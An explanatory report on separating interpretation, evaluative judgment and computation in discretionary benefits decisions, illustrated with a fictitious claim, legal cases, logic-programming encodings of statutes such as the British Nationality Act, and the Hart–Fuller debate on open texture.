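# Interpretation and computation in discretionary benefits decisions

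## The steps of a discretionary benefits decision

A discretionary benefit is a payment or service that a public body may give to a person in need but does not owe to everyone who passes a fixed test. For example, British local authorities make discretionary housing payments to some tenants who cannot cover their rent. The official who handles a claim, usually called a caseworker or decision maker, reads a legal text, finds out about the applicant's circumstances and makes a determination. The determination may be a grant, a refusal or an amount, and it has legal effect for the applicant.

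Some steps, such as comparing an income with a limit, are computation, because a fixed procedure produces the output and leaves no choice to whoever carries it out. Others require someone to interpret the text where more than one reading is open, or to weigh how bad a person's situation is. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether these activities differ in kind. Agencies that buy software must also ask whether they can give some of the work to a machine and the rest to people, and who answers for the result if they do. All three questions are easier to consider for a single decision.

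### An invented claim

The following rule and claimant are fictitious.

> An officer may pay up to 1,200 to a person whose weekly income is at most 450, who has lost the use of her home, and who is in exceptional hardship.

Ms A earns 412 a week. Her flat is intact, but the supplier has cut off its power and her oxygen equipment cannot run.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry responsible for most working-age benefits, publishes a guide for officials who decide claims, *Principles of Decision Making and Evidence*. Under the guide, an official considers the evidence, establishes the facts from it and applies the law to them. This is a fair outline, but "applies the law" covers several steps. In Ms A's case, the officer has to find the facts, decide what the words of the rule mean, judge whether the facts meet them, choose whether to pay and how much, and give reasons.

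Fact-finding often requires judgment, though it can seem the most mechanical of these steps. The official decides whether something is more likely than not, and does not give the claimant the benefit of the doubt. In one of DWP's worked examples, a man with back pain misses a medical examination and explains that he cannot travel by public transport. When the official asks how he manages his shopping, he says he takes the bus every day to his parents' house, which is about as far away as the medical centre. The official decides that his excuse is not enough on its own. No legal text was in dispute, but the official still needed judgment to compare the two statements. Ms A's facts are easier to establish because she has a payslip and the supplier can confirm the disconnection.

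The facts do not settle whether Ms A "has lost the use of her home". On a narrow reading, people lose the use of a home when they cannot get into it or stay in it, for example after a fire or a flood. Ms A can still do both. On a wider reading, she lost the use of her home when she could no longer live there safely. DWP tells its officials to look for definitions in the Acts, the regulations, case law and the Interpretation Act 1978, and lets them use a dictionary if none of these has one. A dictionary will not help the officer much with "use". The drafters may never have thought of a home that is sound but unlivable for one particular person (philosophers of law call this possibility open texture). The officer will probably want to know what the payment is for.

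How an officer reads the phrase also affects which facts they look for. An officer who takes it to mean physical damage has no reason, under that condition at least, to ask about oxygen equipment. An officer may therefore have to go through evidence, facts and law more than once, even though that is a good order for writing up the decision.

If the officer takes the wider reading, she still has to judge whether Ms A is in "exceptional hardship". American immigration law has a similarly worded test, and litigation over it has carefully distinguished the steps of the decision. It is only an analogy, because the test concerns deportation rather than money. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), a man who had overstayed a tourist visa asked to remain because his removal would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to his young son, a US citizen with severe asthma.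 The immigration judge believed every witness and found that the asthma was serious and that the father supported the boy with money and care. The meaning of the phrase was also settled, since the Board of Immigration Appeals had read it to require hardship substantially beyond what a family would ordinarily suffer from a removal.

To decide the claim, the judge still had to weigh the boy's public medical insurance, the years he had lived apart from his father and the grandmother who could help. He concluded that the hardship was not severe enough. Another judge could have accepted the same findings and the same interpretation and reached the opposite conclusion. This step, which comes after the facts and the meaning are settled, is evaluative judgment.

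Once the officer knows what counts as weekly income, the income condition leaves almost nothing to decide, because 412 is below 450. This single comparison is an example of rule-application, which means working out the result that a norm, as the officer understands it, gives for a set of facts.

Even if Ms A meets every condition, she has no right to 1,200. The word "may" lets the officer refuse, and "up to" lets her pay less. The officer might pay the full sum, or 300 towards a backup battery, or nothing if a hospital has already lent Ms A a battery. The American scheme has a similar last stage. After finding a person eligible, the immigration judge decides whether to let him stay, and Congress allows only 4,000 such grants a year. The judge in the asthma case did not reach this stage because he had already refused at the hardship stage.

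The next step is giving reasons. If a DWP decision notice contains no reasons, the claimant generally has a month to ask for a written statement of them, which the department must supply within 14 days or as soon as practicable afterwards. The statement should be personal to the claimant, explain why the official made the decision, and set out the law and how she applied it. For example, "We read loss of use as physical damage, and your flat is undamaged" would give Ms A something to contest, while "You do not meet the conditions" would tell her very little.

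DWP officials call the final result an "outcome decision" and the findings that lead to it "determinations". This can cause confusion, because in ordinary legal usage a determination can also be the final result. The distinction matters in practice because only the outcome decision carries a right of appeal. If the officer turned Ms A down, she would appeal against the refusal, even if the whole argument was about what the word "use" means.

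### Rules and standards

The income limit is a rule because it attaches a set result to stated conditions. "Exceptional hardship" is a standard, a norm in evaluative words that takes judgment to apply. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts on it, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what has happened. Rules therefore typically take more work to write, while standards take more work to use, both for people trying to work out where they stand and for the official who decides. So the effort of drafting a rule is easier to justify when thousands of claims depend on the same point, as they do with income, than for the rare claimant whose oxygen supply has stopped.

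Some of the bad fit that people blame on rules arises because the rules are short. Under a short rule, somebody who earns 451 and is in worse trouble than Ms A gets nothing. Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A legislature could replace "exceptional hardship" with a long table of medical devices and hours without power, which would still be a rule and might fit people's situations quite well.

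The phrase "has lost the use of her home" falls between a rule and a standard. It contains no openly evaluative word, and it works as a rule for a claimant whose house has burned down, but it works more like a standard when applied to Ms A's flat.

Real schemes also mix the two forms. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, describe Swedish social assistance as having one part that follows a national norm and another that covers "reasonable compensation for personal expenses". The mixture reflects a conflict that no drafting technique removes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes this conflict in what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucracies, such as welfare offices, courts and schools, where officials apply public policy to individuals. These officials have to treat everyone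 alike by following rules set in advance, but they also have to respond to each person's circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other.

People fear discretion because it leaves claimants dependent on the morals and moods of unelected officials. They also want it, because public policies have vague and conflicting goals and some claimants are in situations that nobody planned for. Ms A would have reason to want discretion, but a claimant assigned to an unsympathetic officer might well prefer the long table.

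### Three senses of discretion

This report has so far used "discretion" too broadly. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked legal positivism, the view that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what officials have enacted or accepted, and not on its moral merit. As part of that attack, he distinguished three senses of "discretion".

When people say an official has discretion, they sometimes mean only that the official must use judgment because nobody could apply the standard mechanically. In Dworkin's example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The order binds the sergeant, but he has to work out who those men are. At other times, people mean that an official has the final say, like a baseball umpire whose call at second base no other umpire can replace. They may also mean that, on some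 point, the relevant authority has set no standard that binds the official. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men has discretion in this strong sense. Others can criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of spite, but he cannot disobey the order by picking the wrong five.

All three appear in Ms A's claim. Deciding whether there is "exceptional hardship" requires judgment. Whether the officer has the final say depends on whether a tribunal can replace the officer's view with its own, not on the wording of the rule. DWP's decision makers mostly lack the final say, since claimants can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. If the officer is free from any binding standard anywhere, it is in "may" and "up to 1,200", because the rule gives no criteria for choosing between 300 and 900.

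It is debatable whether the official is really free to choose the amount. DWP requires its officials to exercise discretion reasonably and without bias, so standards apply to her choice even where none fixes the amount. The scheme's aim might also be a reason to choose whatever sum gets the oxygen running again. Dworkin's account could allow for this, since it holds that a person is free only of the standards set by a particular authority, and other standards may still apply.

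He objected that the positivists confused two senses of discretion. They reasoned that because hard cases call for judgment, judges in hard cases are bound by nothing. Courts can make a similar mistake. The appeals court in the asthma case had called the hardship finding "discretionary" and for that reason refused to review it. Five other federal appeals courts had taken the same position, and three had disagreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the immigration judge had applied a legal standard to established facts, which is a mixed question of law and fact and therefore open to deferential review. The judge's fact-finding was not reviewable, and neither was the later choice whether to grant relief.

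Justice Alito objected in dissent that such a wide notion of a legal question includes rulings that depend almost entirely on facts, such as a trial judge's refusal to postpone a hearing. Justice Jackson voted with the majority because precedent required it, but doubted that Congress had meant anything so broad. These objections don't refute the distinction between judgment and free choice, but they do suggest that the distinction alone is a poor guide to who should review whose decisions.

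It is clearer to call the weighing of Ms A's hardship evaluative judgment, and to keep "discretion" for the authority to choose among lawful outcomes or to decide finally whether a standard is met. Molander, Grimen and Eriksen (2012), in *Professional Discretion and Accountability in the Welfare State*, make a related distinction between discretion as an area in which an official may decide and discretion as a way of reasoning. The two need different controls. Cutting the ceiling from 1,200 to 600 would narrow the area in which the officer may decide, while making her write down why the oxygen equipment did or did not matter might improve her reasoning without changing that area.

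### What "separable" can mean

People who ask whether interpretation can be separated from computation may have any of three questions in mind.

The conceptual question is whether these steps are different activities. Two officers can agree on every fact about Ms A and disagree about "use". They can also agree about "use" but disagree about hardship, or agree about hardship but award different amounts. This is decent evidence that the steps differ, but it does not show that any of them ever happens alone. In particular, it leaves open whether anyone can apply even the income limit without interpreting it.

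There is also the practical question of whether different people, or people and machines, can carry out the steps. To a large extent they already do. DWP allows its offices to divide a decision maker's functions between staff. In claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, a health professional can write a report that the decision maker then considers with the other evidence. Even the informal explanation may come from a trained officer who did not make the decision. This is convenient but a little odd, because that officer has to explain how someone else weighed the case.

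Software can also carry out some of the steps. Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 45,000 people, was the first municipality in the country to automate decisions on social assistance. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers there and followed the application process through to the decision, noting what the people did and what the technology did. They described the two together as a hybrid actor and acknowledged that separating the process into parts had required simplifications. An agency can evidently divide the tasks between people and software, but it is harder to trace a given result to one or the other.

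The remaining question is whether responsibility should be divided in the same way as the work. Suppose a program checks Ms A's income, a contractor gathers the evidence and an officer judges the hardship, and Ms A wrongly gets nothing. Each could be held responsible for a part. British law instead starts from the *Carltona* principle, set out in a 1943 Court of Appeal judgment. Officials decide on behalf of a minister who remains accountable to Parliament, so the law treats their decisions as the minister's, even if the minister never saw the file.

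Courts may also review together steps that analysis separates. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), a man from El Salvador sought asylum after a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The question was whether the undisputed facts amounted to "persecution". A unanimous Court held that judges must review the agency's fact-finding and its application of the law under one deferential test, and may overturn the conclusion only if any reasonable adjudicator would have to disagree. The Court relied on the statute and a 1992 precedent, and did not suggest that finding facts and applying a standard are the same activity. It did not rule on the meaning of "persecution", because the family had not challenged the agency's definition and the government agreed that courts decide such purely legal questions afresh.

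Answering one of these questions therefore doesn't answer the others. An agency can split up work whose parts aren't clearly distinct conceptually, and the law can hold one person responsible for what several people and a program did together. Later sections test each meaning of separability against the evidence, starting with the comparison of 412 with 450, the part of Ms A's claim that looks easiest to hand over.

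## What a program does when it applies a rule

Anyone can compare 412 with 450 on paper, and people used to do such work for a living. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) introduced the digital computer by comparing it with a human computer, a clerk who calculates using a book of rules and a supply of paper. The clerk follows the rules, "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail", and gets a different set for each new job.

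The machine has a store in place of a human computer's paper and rule book, an executive unit that carries out single operations, such as adding two numbers, and a control unit that takes the instructions in the right order. Some instructions are conditional. For example, the machine goes to another instruction if a certain position in the store contains 0, and otherwise carries on to the next one. An income test needs little more than this. The machine subtracts the limit from the income, and the result determines which instruction it goes to. In Turing's account, somebody writes a program by asking a human computer how he does the job and turning the answer into a table of instructions.

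Turing defines the clerk's role by his lack of authority, and how clever he is doesn't come into it. He may notice that the rules give an absurd result for the figures in front of him, but as long as he is computing he has to write the result down. So people can compute too, and the line between computation and the other steps of a decision runs between activities, whoever carries them out. Ms A's officer is computing when she checks the payslip against the limit, and stops when she turns to the hardship. (Whether a machine follows rules at all, or only behaves as if it did, is a separate dispute among philosophers.)

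A program's output can also be unpredictable without being chosen. Turing mentions machines with an instruction to throw a die and store the number. A benefits program with such an instruction might pay 300 to one claimant and 900 to her neighbour in the same situation, but nobody would have chosen either sum for a reason.

### Ms A's rule as a program

One common way to encode legislation is to write each conclusion with its conditions underneath. The fictitious rule for Ms A might look like this:

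```
payable(Person, Amount) if
    weekly_income(Person, Income)
    and Income <= 450
    and lost_use_of_home(Person)
    and exceptional_hardship(Person)
    and officer_chooses(Person, Amount)
    and Amount <= 1200
```

Suppose the officer has entered 412 as Ms A's weekly income and wants to know whether she can pay 300 towards a backup battery. The program starts from the conclusion and works back through the conditions. It finds 412, compares it with 450 and moves on without help.

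The program cannot work out the value of `lost_use_of_home`, because no other line defines the phrase and no arithmetic will settle it. The phrase is only a label, and the program would run the same way if the label were `condition_2`. The officer has to enter true or false for it, and then for `exceptional_hardship`. If she enters true for both and chooses 300, the last comparison succeeds and the program outputs that the payment is allowed. Any other combination of the two answers produces a refusal. She has to decide whether an intact but unlivable flat counts as a lost home before she enters her answer.

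In *Legal Theory and Legal KBS* (1994), the computer scientist Bench-Capon wrote a very similar program for an imaginary benefit, which required the claimant to be over 65, live in the United Kingdom and seem deserving to the judge. Bench-Capon then rewrote the program so that every condition, even that the claimant's age was over 65, held only if the judge accepted it. He thought programmers could leave the judge's acceptance out of the code, provided that users remembered that each "yes" they entered was a separate legal decision. A judge who enters "yes" is deciding the point, while a claimant's adviser is only predicting what the judge will decide.

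This is persuasive for residence but less so for the comparison. An officer can doubt that 412 is the right figure, or that some payment should count as income, but once she accepts both numbers, she has nothing left to assent to. Bench-Capon imagines a judge who treats a worn-out claimant of 55 as though she were 65, and admits that this would be a fairly extreme interpretation. Even that judge would be reinterpreting "age" without changing the arithmetic.

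Drafters often put the two kinds of condition side by side on purpose. Bench-Capon, who had worked for the Department of Health and Social Security (DHSS), the ministry that then ran British benefits, recalled a pension for married women who were too ill for paid work and for "a substantial amount" of their normal household duties. By writing "substantial", the drafters avoided having to define household duties. Adjudicators then treated similar women very differently, until a tribunal read the phrase more generously than the policy makers had intended and the policy makers had the legislation amended. A program that took the phrase as a true-or-false input would not have needed changing when the tribunal ruled.

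### The British Nationality Act program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known attempt to run a statute in this way, by six computer scientists at Imperial College London. Sadri, then a student, took two months in 1983 to translate about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, without expert legal help. Prolog programs are made up of conditions and conclusions like those above. The complete translation had about 500 rules, and the team ran about 150 of them on a small computer.

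Sergot and colleagues chose the British Nationality Act partly because it was new, fairly self-contained and still free of case law. Under its first section, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if a parent is a citizen or is settled there. The program replaces each legal concept with the conditions that define it until it reaches concepts that the Act leaves undefined, for which it needs another source. Sergot and colleagues list five ways of settling a condition: applying another encoded rule, looking up stored data, calculating (for example, whether one date falls after another), asking the user, and asking an expert about other legislation.

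In the worked example, the user enters that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father, along with various facts about William's own status. The program reports that Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984 and gives the section under which he qualified. The user can also call up the chain of rules behind the answer. The program is useful in a case like Peter's because the chain is long and a tired official could easily miss a link.

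The Act also contains vague phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The team took the simplest approach and assumed that these conditions were satisfied, then attached them to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". The same method gives the answer that Ms A may receive up to 1,200 if she has lost the use of her home and is in exceptional hardship, which is accurate but already known to her caseworker.

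Sergot and colleagues handled discretion in much the same way. One clause lets the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, treat a period of twelve months as six years. They wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another for the discretionary case, with the extra condition that the Secretary of State decides to apply it. The line `officer_chooses` in Ms A's program copies this approach. It records that a choice is needed and who has to make it, but does not help to make it.

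The programmers did some of the interpretation when they wrote the code. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog can handle "not" by counting a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. If the programmers had used this method for both negatives in the provision, the program would have failed to prove that the unknown parents qualified, treated them as not qualifying, taken the contrary as shown and denied the baby citizenship. Sergot and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of the Act's intended effect. They avoided it by having the program ask the user for the negative facts about the parents.

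"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" describes turning the Act into a program. The Act does not state explicitly when a foundling becomes a citizen, so the programmers had to decide. They thought the wording pointed to the moment of birth, but chose the day of discovery because nobody would know exactly when the child was born. This was a sensible simplification, but it also settled a small legal question.

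The legal academic Philip Leith attacked the program in 1986 and returned to the argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). He objects that the builders of such systems assumed the law had a core meaning that people could find, agree on and write down. Legislation, he argues, has to be interpreted in a social context, usually by two sides who want it to mean different things. On this view, whoever writes a logic program has already assumed the interpretation it needs. Leith imagines two litigants in court, each waving a printout in his own favour. His interviews with barristers gave him some evidence. One who specialised in licensing law said that earlier cases had defined every word of the statute, but that the parties would still fight over the smallest point.

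The foundling rule supports Leith, since the programmers settled the date of citizenship for their own convenience. So does the team's remark that they usually had little difficulty identifying the intended meaning, because a new Act that nobody had yet litigated would look clear to almost any reader. However, the team said plainly that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning, and Leith is harshest about people who promised to capture a lawyer's expertise in a program. His objection also doesn't show that the program gives wrong answers, since an assumed reading may be the right one, as it probably is in Peter's case.

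Bench-Capon, replying to a similar attack by another critic, conceded that it might be a fair criticism of the original Nationality Act program, but not of later systems that gave the user a larger role. Morris (2020), in a thesis at the University of Alberta, suggests treating an encoding as one interpretation of the law, without claiming that it is the correct one. This seems the best reply available, though it grants Leith's main point. An agency must still explain whose interpretation it has installed, and encoders who work separately may well produce different ones. The answers that users type in raise the same difficulty. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, notes in its review of the program, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), that only courts and tribunals can settle the vague terms authoritatively, so an output that rests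 on a user's reading may not match theirs.

### Several lawful answers

A program that must return either true or false for "lost the use of her home" cannot show that both answers may be open. The s(LAW) system, which Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) built in Madrid, represents both possibilities. They tested it on the rules for places in the region's publicly funded secondary schools. A school place is not a cash benefit, but these rules resemble benefits rules in having many fixed conditions and a small margin of discretion for each school.

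The system uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which one program can have several solutions, each internally consistent. The rules on living near the school have an exception for *force majeure*, an abnormal event outside anyone's control, but no list of such events exists in advance. The encoders therefore wrote two lines. One makes force majeure hold if the program cannot show that it is absent, and the other makes it absent if the program cannot show that it holds. Either assumption is stable once made, so the program produces one solution with force majeure and another without it.

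The program takes the encoded rules and the evidence about each pupil, which may be positive, negative or missing. It returns whether the pupil may get a place, on what assumptions, and why, in ordinary sentences. Arias and colleagues tested the program on six invented pupils. The first had a sibling at the school, came from a large family and held the English certificate that the bilingual stream required, so she got a place with no assumptions. The second differed only in lacking the certificate, and did not get a place. The third lived outside the district and had no sibling at the school, and could get a place only if force majeure applied. When the researchers excluded that assumption, the program found no solution. For the fourth, they left out whether the family received a minimum-income payment and whether the pupil had the certificate, and the program found that the pupil could get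 a place if both were assumed to be true.

Admission of the last two pupils depended on the schools' discretion. One school gave preference to foreign pupils, and the program returned a solution in which the fifth pupil got a place on that ground. Another gave preference to a particular ethnic group. The program rejected the sixth pupil, with the explanation that the criterion promoted diversity but was unlawful because it discriminated by race.

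The encoders made the legal judgments that the program may appear to have made about the two policies. They entered as facts that both criteria promote diversity and that the ethnic one is racial discrimination. They entered no such objection to the preference for foreign pupils, though a lawyer might well want to argue the point. The program usefully applies these judgments to the right cases and displays them where people can see them.

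For Ms A, a system like this could return a refusal on the narrow reading of "use" and a possible payment on the wider one, with a note of what each answer assumes. The officer would still choose the reading, judge the hardship and set the amount. Arias and colleagues want this division, with a program checking the regulated part of a procedure and setting out the lawful options for the body that holds the discretion. They report that most Spanish legal scholars reject full automation of discretionary powers.

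They also warn that a regulated decision, in which the authority has no choice once an applicant meets the conditions, is often far from mechanical. A Spanish city council must grant a planning licence to anyone who satisfies the planning rules, but deciding whether a project satisfies them can require complex legal interpretation. Similarly, removing the officer's discretion over Ms A's payment would not make the word "use" any easier to interpret.

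### Checking the reasons for a decision

An agency can also let a person decide first and use the program as a check. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, outlined such a system for Supplementary Benefit, which the Imperial College group turned to after its work on nationality. This British benefit was for people whose resources did not meet their needs, and it included single payments for "an exceptional need". The legislation was about 600 pages long, and the DHSS clerks who applied it had no legal training and relied on an official manual of about the same length. In the proposed system, a clerk would record an assessment, the program would point out any conflicts with the encoded rules, and the clerk would resolve them.

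Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a program that checks the reasons an agency gives. They worked on CalFresh, California's version of the main US food-assistance programme. A county that refuses or stops the benefit must send the person a notice explaining why.

The checker takes in the state's eligibility regulations, the explanation in a notice and the facts of the case. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates the regulations into logical rules, each with a reference to its source, and the explanation into the same form. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions among logical statements, then tests whether the rules, facts, explanation and outcome can all be true together. The checker outputs "consistent" or "inconsistent" and, if inconsistent, lists the provisions involved. An "inconsistent" result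 means the stated reasons do not support the outcome, though the person may still be ineligible for some other reason.

In one real case, a man in San Diego lived alone and worked part-time in a shop. The county ended his benefit because his income was over the limit. It had converted his pay and his unemployment benefit into monthly amounts of $728.11 and $1,950.30, for a total of $2,678.41. The checker compared this total with a limit of $2,082 and found the notice consistent. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the checker reported a contradiction and cited the income provision.

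They repeated this with 50 hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, and paired each with a reversed version. The solver classified all of them correctly except in the student cases, where it was right 90 per cent of the time. It was much worse at identifying the provision at fault, even for income, which might seem the most mechanical of the five topics. On a scale where 1 means naming every relevant provision and no others, it scored 0.83 for citizenship and only 0.51 for income.

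The test was fairly easy, because a notice that cites excessive income as the reason for *granting* a benefit contradicts itself, and few caseworkers would send it. Unjustified refusals are more worrying, and a consistency check can miss them. The income rule that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla print makes households over the limit ineligible but does not make anyone eligible, so refusing a household with no income does not contradict that rule on its own.

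The San Diego case also shows that people had to settle what counted as income and which limit applied before the solver could compare two numbers. The hearing decision mentions two limits for a person living alone, an ordinary limit of $1,354 and a limit of $2,082 for people with a special eligibility status. The man's income was over both, so the choice of limit made no difference to him, but it would decide the claim of somebody with $1,700. He also said that someone had told him his unemployment benefit would not count, and without it he would have been well under either limit. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla accept that their rules cannot fully capture open-textured standards and discretionary judgments.

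### Decision trees and scoring tools

All these programs test conditions that are either met or not met. A decision tree does the same in a fixed order. For Ms A, the first question would be whether her income is at most 450. "No" leads to a refusal, and "yes" leads to the questions about her home and then hardship. Sergot and colleagues drew the beginning of such a tree for citizenship, with questions about date of birth, place of birth and parents, and noted that each complete branch corresponds to one rule.

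A simple decision tree can contain hard questions. Leith gives the example of a British health website that asked parents whether their child was finding it "extremely difficult to breathe". The parent has to judge what counts as extreme, and the software then only has to follow the "yes" or "no" branch.

A weighted scoring tool gives points for several factors, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold or with other people's totals. This is also computation, but a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a tool gives up to 20 points for low income, 30 for losing the use of a home and up to 50 for hardship, and recommends payment at 60 points or more. If the officer reads "use" narrowly, Ms A gets no points for her home, but with 20 for income and 45 for hardship she reaches 65 and qualifies. The tree would have refused her at the second question.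 Her rule joins its conditions with "and", so on that reading the tree follows the rule, while the scoring tool applies a more generous one.

The weights are evaluative judgments too. Whoever set them decided how much hardship makes up for an intact home, although the rule does not require that comparison. Other areas of law do require factors to be balanced but do not specify how. Arias and colleagues mention the division of property after a divorce, where the relevant factors are known but their relative importance is not. A scoring tool for such cases has to supply weights that the law left to the judge, whether its designers choose them by hand or derive them from past decisions with a statistical model.

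A scoring scheme can also let people award some of the points. Arias and colleagues describe an imaginary scheme for places in public homes for the elderly, in which income and health determine 90 per cent of the points and a team of professionals awards the other 10 per cent on criteria its members agree on. If the total is 100, the team cannot reverse the order of two applicants whose scores for income and health are more than 10 points apart. When the gap is smaller, the team can decide who gets the room.

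## Reading a rule by its purpose

Ms A's program can run only after an officer has entered whether she has lost the use of her home. The officer's answer may depend on what the payment is for. Suppose the scheme's aim, according to its guidance (fictitious, like the rule), is to keep people safe when they cannot live at home. The officer then looks for circumstances that matter to this aim. Ms A could die if she stayed in the flat without oxygen, so the narrow reading of "use" would exclude someone the scheme seems meant to help. The officer can choose the wider reading because the rule's wording allows it.

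The same officer may then meet a man whose flat has flooded and who earns 451 a week. The rule's purpose is a reason to help him too, but "at most 450" can be read only one way. If she pays him, she is using the purpose to override the words rather than to understand them, as she did in Ms A's case. Legal philosophers disagree about whether anyone can distinguish these two uses. They also disagree about whether an official who sees nothing to interpret has already relied on the purpose without noticing. If so, an agency cannot send the clear cases to a program and the unclear ones to a person without first making a judgment about purpose.

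### Aristotle on equity

Aristotle, in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, describes equity as correcting a law in the light of what its makers wanted. He argues that lawmakers have to speak in general terms, but that on some matters no general statement is right for every case. They settle for what is right in most cases, knowing it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither them nor the law for this, because human affairs are irregular. When the general statement does not fit a case, he thinks the right course is to say "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". He compares such a decision to the lead rule that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

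Following Aristotle, the officer would ask what the drafters would have done if they had met the man on 451, but she would have to work out their answer herself. They might have told her to pay him. They might also have said that they knew some people would be just over the limit and wanted a limit anyway. Ms A's case is no easier, because the drafters could have said that medical equipment was the health service's responsibility.

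His account suggests that general law deals with ordinary cases and somebody's judgment deals with those it does not fit. He adds that some matters cannot be brought under a law and need a decree for the particular case. The words "may" and "up to 1,200" leave the officer a similar kind of decision. He does not explain how to tell when a case that looks ordinary is an exception.

### The vehicle in the park

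The modern debate began with a lecture that the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave at Harvard in 1957. One of his targets was American legal realism, whose most extreme supporters denied that rules control what courts decide. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate or make rules. He called these instances the core of a word's meaning, and the debatable cases around them the penumbra.

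Facts in the penumbra are not already classified, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word covers them. Hart pointed out that logic cannot make that decision, because it only gives a conclusion once somebody has chosen an interpretation.

Hart also described a bad way to make the choice. A judge pictures a standard vehicle, notes that it runs on land, carries a person and moves under its own power, then treats these three features as the test of a vehicle in every context. The test would keep electric toy cars out of the park and let bicycles in, regardless of the rule's purpose. Encoders could make the same mistake in Ms A's case if they pictured a burnt-out house and defined loss of use as structural damage.

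Hart returned to the park example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), and explained why the purpose of a rule may not settle a doubtful case either. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled too. People who ban vehicles from a park have decided that peace and quiet matter more than driving there, but not whether they matter more than the pleasure of children in electric toy cars, which they never thought about. An official who settles that question makes the aim more definite. If Hart is right, an officer who reads Ms A's rule by its purpose is partly creating that purpose. The drafters decided to spend money on families whose houses flood, but perhaps nobody decided whether to spend it on patients whose equipment has no power.

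Hart called this feature of rules open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Bix (1991) shows in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that the two used it differently. Waismann argued that no definition of an empirical word can rule out every possible doubt, and he used far-fetched examples, such as a cat that grows to a gigantic size. Hart's examples were things that the drafters could easily have imagined but did not have in mind. Ms A's case is of Hart's kind, since power cuts and home oxygen are both fairly common.

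*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that open texture also differs from ordinary vagueness, which drafters can foresee. Anyone who writes a rule requiring drivers to use their lights after dark knows that it will be unclear at dusk. "Exceptional hardship" is vague in this way, whereas "has lost the use of her home" may have looked clear until Ms A applied.

Bix doubts that Hart's argument is really about language. Officials could remove much of the uncertainty by fixing a definition and applying it rigidly. Hart knew this but thought they should not, because they would be settling questions "in advance, but also in the dark". On this reading, Hart is recommending that officials leave themselves room to choose, and an agency could write a rigid definition into its software but would be making a bad policy decision. Bix also notes that Hart writes as if the same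 "we" both made the rule and applied it. Ms A's officer did not make the rule, so when she completes its aim she does a little of the legislature's work.

On Hart's account, much of Ms A's claim can still be sorted into clear and unclear parts. Comparing 412 with 450 belongs to the core, and so does a house that has burned down. An agency could leave such points to a program and keep its officers for cases like the intact flat. Hart accepted that even vague standards have extreme cases that nobody would dispute, so "exceptional hardship" also has something like a core.

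### The truck and the sleeping passenger

The Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958). He asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and other citizens who thought it an eyesore appealed to the ban on vehicles. A truck is about as standard a vehicle as a car, yet few people would feel that the ban obviously settles the matter.

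Fuller argued that the car is an easy case because nobody has to decide which purpose the ban serves. It might exist to keep the park quiet or to protect people strolling there, and a noisy car is objectionable for both reasons. People know "without thinking" that the car must stay out, but they know this because they have a rough idea of what the rule is for. The truck on its pedestal makes no noise and endangers nobody, so that case doesn't look clear, even though the word "vehicle" has the same meaning in both.

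In Fuller's other example, a statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station, and an officer arrests two men. One is a passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expects readers to say no.

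Schauer prefers Fuller's example of the sleeping passenger to his example of the truck, because one can argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, but the passenger is asleep by any ordinary definition. He also points out that Fuller's examples work only because the words of the rule have a meaning that conflicts with the sensible result. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead of mounting a truck, nobody would have thought of the ban on vehicles.

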